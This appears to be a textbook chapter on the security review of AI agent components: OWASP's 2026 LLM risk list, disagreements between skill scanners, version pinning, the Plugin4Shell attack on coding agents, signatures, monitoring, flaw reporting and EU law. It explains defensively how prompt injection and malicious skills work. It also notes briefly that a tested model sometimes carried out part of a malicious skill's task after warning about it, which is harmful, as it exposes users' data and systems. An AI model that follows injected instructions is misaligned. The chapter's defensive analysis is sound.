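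The organisers of a shared test could publish a sample of its questions, keep the rest private and add new ones regularly. If a model did much better on the old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty, its developers would have to explain why. Organisers of security tests should publish less, because a working attack is useful to anyone who reads it. Chaturvedi and colleagues published only shortened versions of their prompts and offer the full text on request for verification.

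## Shared security review before and after release

Laboratories that share code can also share the work of checking it. For example, many other laboratories may use the student's skill for evidence tables. Few users will read all its instructions, but a marketplace could review it once for everyone, and anyone who later found a flaw could warn all its users. The table covers such a component from when the review is prepared until the component is no longer used.

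| Step | Who does it | What it can achieve | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common risk list | Security practitioners, through a body such as OWASP | Gives reviewers a common set of flaws to look for | Attacks nobody has thought of |
| Automated scan | The marketplace | Finds known malware and risky patterns in thousands of components | Harmful requests in ordinary language |
| Human check | The marketplace or a careful builder | Finds behaviour that doesn't fit the stated purpose | A well-disguised attack |
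| Signed, fixed version | The publisher signs it and the user's software checks it | Detects changes since the review | Harm that was already there |
| Monitoring | The builder | Finds new advisories and unexpected connections | Theft that looks like normal use |
| Flaw reporting | Whoever finds a flaw, and the makers who can fix it | Corrects what the review missed | Flaws that finders keep to themselves |
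| Withdrawal | The publisher and the marketplace | Stops new installations | Copies already installed |

Marketplaces may do only some of this. ClawHub scans each skill and uses a language model to assess the results, but signing skills was still only a proposal in June 2026, according to Koc and colleagues.

### The OWASP list

In early August 2026, OWASP published the third version of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, the best-known list of what reviewers should look for. Earlier versions relied on practitioners' judgement. According to the security vendor ReversingLabs, the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents for the new version, from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for classification software to sort them by risk. A vote by practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

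Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the resulting list and the changes since 2025. The examples in the last column apply the list to the literature assistant.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A hidden sentence in a paper changes the answer |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The assistant reveals an unpublished result |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The notebook tool can delete entries as well as add them |
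| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | The stranger's PubMed server turns malicious |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the 600 fine-tuning examples |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | One request triggers so many model calls that it uses up the budget |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The assistant invents a dose |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | A user extracts the system prompt or the tool descriptions |
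| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A search returns a passage the user isn't allowed to see |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | A browser runs a script contained in an answer |

The ranks are relative, so a fall doesn't mean a risk has shrunk. Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened its definition. The order is also a poor guide to any particular application. For instance, the student can fix the notebook tool in an hour, but nobody can fully prevent prompt injection.

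### Why prompt injection is still first

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP concedes that prompt injection would miss the top ten if the ranking used only recorded incidents. It stays in first place because of the vote. OWASP argues that the incident count understates the risk because teams work hard to stop these attacks and few clear cases reach a public database, though a simpler explanation is that the attacks are rare.

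A low incident count doesn't show that the defences work, because a lack of attackers would also keep it low. It would help to know how many attacks the defended applications blocked, or whether undefended ones suffer more attacks, but nobody seems to have published these figures.

Some of the evidence suggests that few criminals are trying to compromise the models. In Gray Swan's tests, a few attempts were enough to compromise some 2026 models most of the time, and small teams rarely spend much on defence. If many criminals were trying, there would probably be more known victims. They may still have easier methods, such as the stolen access tokens in the Drift case or the fake prerequisites in ClawHavoc.

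However, the public record certainly misses cases. Vulnerability databases mainly cover published software, so an attack on a private application may never be listed. A researcher who reads a manipulated summary may also never learn that it was manipulated. The record also depends on how people classify incidents. Shifat and colleagues, for instance, found that prompt injection was one of the three most common categories in the security advisories they classified.

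This suggests that successful attacks are still uncommon and that the record undercounts them by an unknown amount. The first-place ranking is therefore a forecast rather than a measurement, based on the reasonable expectation that agents with more access will attract more attackers. OWASP's advice to limit what a deceived model can do is sound even if that forecast is wrong, because the same limits reduce the damage from the model's own mistakes.

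The gap is reversed for misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom but which ranked near the top by incidents. It rose only two places because incidents had so little weight. Voters may have ranked it low because security practitioners think first of attackers, and misinformation can occur without one. The choice of sources may also have widened the gap, since a database of AI harm is an obvious place to record a chatbot's false statements. Even so, seventh place is probably too low for a research tool.

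### Scanners that disagree

ClawHub uses three scanners. VirusTotal runs a skill's files through about seventy antivirus engines. A static analyser searches the code and text for risky patterns without running the code. SkillSpector, from NVIDIA, assesses what a skill's instructions and declared capabilities would let an agent do.

Koc and colleagues, most of whom work for NVIDIA or for the foundation behind OpenClaw, compared the three scanners on 67,453 skills as they stood on 31 May 2026. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the 67,453. Any two scanners agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

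The scanners disagree largely because they look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the registry judged malicious. SkillSpector flagged 14 of those, but 19,209 of the 25,504 skills judged suspicious. These figures don't show which scanner is more accurate, because the registry's verdicts came from a language model that was given the scanners' results.

*After the Party* (2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with a separate reference standard on 276 cases. Static analysis found only 21.7% of the bad skills and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the good ones. About 75% of its flags were correct, but the three percentages imply that roughly 39% of the cases were bad skills. In a marketplace with few bad skills, a much smaller share of its flags would be correct.

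In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a scanner to find out which attacks static analysis misses. The scanner adds up scores for risky patterns, unusual statistics, the path of data through the code, odd combinations of packages, and differences between what a skill declares and what it does. They tested it on 2,000 real skills, which they treated as harmless, and 266 malicious skills they had made themselves. It caught 62% of the malicious skills. The table shows six of the 16 types of attack.

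| What the malicious skill did | Samples | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sent data to an attacker | 28 | 92.9% |
| Hid its code inside other data | 28 | 92.9% |
| Contained an undisguised harmful command | 29 | 82.8% |
| Gave the agent harmful instructions in ordinary language | 12 | 41.7% |
| Fetched and ran a script from elsewhere | 29 | 27.6% |
| Deleted or damaged the user's files | 11 | 0% |

The scanner missed every file-deleting skill because they use the same commands as a legitimate clean-up script. Whether a deletion is harmful depends on which files the user wanted to keep, and the code doesn't record that. The test included only 11 of these skills, so the true detection rate for them could be as high as about 24%. Real attackers may disguise their work better than the researchers did, so the detection rates measured for the other types could be too high.

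A language model can catch some of what pattern matching misses. Chen and colleagues ran some of their malicious skills with Claude Opus 4.6 in an isolated environment and counted how often the model mentioned the threat. It mentioned the threat for 84% of the skills that ran a compiled program, compared with 42% for static analysis. Static analysis did better on code hidden inside other data, at 93% compared with 56% for the model. Even after warning about a threat, the model sometimes carried out part of the task.

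### When nearly every alert is false

Even a far better scanner would produce mostly false alarms, because malicious skills are rare. In early 2026, 0.16% of the skills in the large indexes were confirmed as malicious. At that rate, a marketplace of 100,000 skills would contain 160 malicious ones. A scanner that detected 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones would raise 152 correct alarms and 4,992 false ones.

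| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Harmless | 4,992 | 94,848 | 99,840 |
| Total | 5,144 | 94,856 | 100,000 |

Only 152 of the 5,144 alerts are correct, or 3.0%. In general, if *p* is the share of malicious skills, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate,

share of alerts that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With the rates measured for Chen and colleagues' scanner, about 62% and 5%, the share of correct alerts falls to 2%. During the ClawHavoc campaign, when 11.9% of ClawHub's skills were malicious, 72% of the imaginary scanner's alerts would have been correct. A vendor can therefore report a high share of correct alerts just by testing on a collection with many malicious skills.

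A flagged skill has about a 1 in 34 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 625 for a skill picked at random and 1 in 11,900 for one that passes. An alert therefore justifies a closer look at the skill, but not a public accusation against its author.

For half the alerts to be correct, the scanner's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.15%. A marketplace could instead act only when two scanners agree. If the second scanner had the same rates and its errors were independent, 37% of the remaining alerts would be correct. But real scanners inspect different things, so this rule would also discard many true alerts. On ClawHub, requiring VirusTotal and SkillSpector to agree would have kept the alerts for at most 14 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict.

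### A closer look at flagged skills

A cheaper way to remove false alarms is to look at the project around a skill. A skill that reads passwords looks alarming on its own but makes sense in the repository of a password manager. Holzbauer and colleagues automated this comparison in March 2026. They took skills that two scanners had both flagged and had a language model compare each one with the description and a few code files from its repository. This check left only 0.52% of the flagged cases suspicious. It cost about one cent per skill, so checking all 5,144 alerts in the example would cost about $50.

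That is a very good price, but the study shows only how many alerts the check removes, not how many real attacks it would wrongly clear, because the researchers had no known malicious skills to test it on. The model also received at most three code files per repository, and 100 lines of each. Two people examined 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them harmless. With so small a sample, that result is still compatible with up to 15% of the flagged repositories being harmful.

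People have to make the final decision in doubtful cases, and that takes time. One person would need about five months to read 5,144 flagged skills at ten minutes each. Reviewers also make mistakes. When Pandey and colleagues had reviewers look for threats their scanner had missed, the lead reviewer checked the files and rejected two plausible claims. One reviewer had mistaken a random identifier for a way of tracking the user's device.

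When a verdict changes, their team also generally applies a more severe one at once but has a person approve a milder one first. A shared review could adopt the same rule, since a false alarm inconveniences one author but a wrongly cleared attack can reach every user.

### Approved components that change

A review covers only the files the reviewer saw. If a skill sends the agent to a web page for further instructions, whoever controls the page can change those instructions after the review without editing the skill. A plugin's author can do the same with an update. The security company AIR says it tested this by publishing its own plugin, which reached more than 26,000 agents before it was removed.

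The usual protection is *pinning*, or setting the software to run one exact version. But pinning a program doesn't necessarily pin the other packages it needs. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server in the laboratory of the security company Corelight that was pinned to one release but ran with 15 different sets of packages in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one for encryption. The program that started the server ignored the project's list of exact versions and fetched fresh packages whenever it rebuilt the installation.

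Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them could fetch new packages. This is risky because an attacker who hijacks a package may need only a few hours to do harm. In June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

Freezing everything does work. Corelight installed five servers once from complete lists of exact package versions, each with a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. It switched off updates and started the servers 457 times over two weeks, and no package changed. But frozen packages become outdated. When the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions it would otherwise have fetched, including some that mattered for security. Someone therefore has to watch for new flaws and update the list on purpose.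 James Lagermann, who ran the tests, has his own servers checked every night. For the literature assistant, a weekly check is more realistic.

### Plugin4Shell

Even a correct pin fails if the software doesn't check what it has installed. In September 2026, AIR disclosed this kind of flaw in four major coding agents and called it Plugin4Shell. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) describes how it works.

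Developers usually keep plugins in Git, which stores every version of a project as a *commit* identified by a hash. After reviewing a plugin, a marketplace records the approved commit's hash, and the agent uses that hash to request the commit from Git. Git also lets developers name lines of development, called *branches*. An attacker who controlled the repository could use the approved hash as a branch name, and Git could then deliver that branch instead. Three of the agents had this weakness, and Gemini CLI had a related one. None of the four checked afterwards that the installed commit was the approved one.

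Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the malicious version could replace an installed plugin as soon as the marketplace approved its next update, without any mistake by the user. The attacker could be the plugin's author or someone who had taken over an abandoned repository. AIR separately reports that 925 skills in active use had been hijacked from their original maintainers, though this is a vendor's own count.

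AIR found the flaw in May and told the four makers in June. By the time it published, they had responded very differently.

| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, since Google is ending the product |

GitHub replied that its site forbids branch names that imitate a hash, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. This rule protects plugins stored on GitHub, but Copilot can also install plugins from other sites, some of which allow such names. Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer product, Antigravity.

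Some plugins may not be pinned. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) warns that anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets the author's latest published version, with no check of version or content. AIR and Red Hat were probably describing different marketplaces. If the student uses a coding agent on her laptop, she should update the agent and switch off automatic plugin updates.

### Signatures and inventories

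Digital signatures can protect components as well as messages. The publisher calculates a hash of the files and signs it with a private key, and the user's software verifies the signature with the publisher's public key. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool that does this for models, which can consist of many very large files.

Signatures would have stopped some uses of Plugin4Shell. Someone who takes over an abandoned repository normally doesn't have the original author's key, so the agent could reject the new files. But an author who turns malicious can still sign the harmful version, and a poisoned model has a valid signature if it was poisoned before the publisher signed it.

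A *software bill of materials* is an inventory of an application's components. The two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. The student's inventory would include the exact base model, the embedding model, the skill, the MCP server, every software package and the fine-tuning examples. An inventory doesn't find flaws by itself, but when somebody announces a flaw in a component, she can see within minutes whether it affects the assistant. For the remote PubMed server, she can record only the address.

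### Monitoring

An agent can also do something harmful when its components haven't changed. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, argues in ReversingLabs' article that inspection can't make an agent secure, because it behaves differently each time it runs. He would rather invest in noticing failures quickly and correcting their causes than in more approval steps.

He is right that a review can't approve actions in advance when the model chooses them while it runs. But as Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, points out in the same article, a builder can still set the agent's permissions in advance, even when the model is unpredictable. The laboratory needs both fixed permissions and monitoring. Read-only access to the database prevents the assistant from altering a dose, and an alert when it contacts a web address for the first time might reveal a leak that the permissions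 allowed.

### Who should hear about a flaw

Suppose the postdoctoral researcher discovers that a hidden sentence in a paper can make the assistant send an internal result to an outside address. The model followed the sentence, the shared framework let the request through, and the student had put papers and internal documents in one collection. If only the model's developer, only the framework's maintainers or only the student hears about it, only part of the problem might be fixed. If the same sentence works on other companies' models, those companies need to know too.

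Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a system for reporting flaws. People who find a flaw would use a standard form to list the affected systems and explain how to reproduce the flaw. Companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who investigate in good faith. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every model maker, application builder and hosting company it concerns. The proposal suits specialised applications because many of them share components. Its main weakness is that it depends on someone funding the centre and on companies acting on the reports.

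When there are no agreed rules, a software maker can fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, as happened with OpenCode, a popular open-source coding agent. At the end of August 2026, the company Pillar Security privately reported that a malicious MCP server could run its own code on a Windows user's computer during login. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* reports that OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, considered malicious servers outside the threats it defends against. Anomaly fixed the flaw on 28 September but published neither an advisory nor a CVE number, the public identifier that scanners look up, so users who rely on scanners had no warning that they needed to update.

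### Legal duties

In the European Union, some of this reporting is now compulsory. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices that companies supply in the EU. Its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale by then. A maker who learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the notification.

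A demonstration by researchers, such as those of Plugin4Shell and the OpenCode flaw, doesn't trigger the duty by itself. A made-up dose in the model's output is not a vulnerability in the Act's sense if no attacker caused it, but a weakness to prompt injection probably is. An application that people use only through a website generally falls outside the Act, unless it is part of a product that they install. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is also exempt.

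Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to keep an inventory of at least the main components and publish information about flaws once they have fixed them. If the Act applies to a product like OpenCode, fixing a flaw without disclosing it would normally break the publication rule.

Whether other laws apply depends on what an application does and whose data it holds. Under EU data protection law, an organisation, including a university, that discovers a leak of personal data must normally tell the authority within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of chatbots to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system. It exempts systems that serve only scientific research, which probably includes the literature assistant. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to the assistant because the laboratory doesn't supply it to anyone. It would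 apply if the student founded a company after her thesis and sold the assistant as a program.

### Withdrawal

A marketplace can delete a malicious component's listing within minutes, but copies already on users' computers keep working. Discontinuing a product also leaves existing copies in place. Every installed copy of Gemini CLI stays vulnerable until its owner removes it, and some owners may never learn that they should.

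A marketplace could reach more of them by publishing a list of withdrawn versions that every agent checks before it loads a skill or plugin. The marketplace could then switch off software on other people's computers, so users should see the reason for a withdrawal and be able to override it if it is mistaken. Deleting the component doesn't undo what it has done. If the skill for evidence tables turned out to steal passwords, the student would have to remove it, cancel every access token the assistant could reach, and use the log to find out what it had sent.
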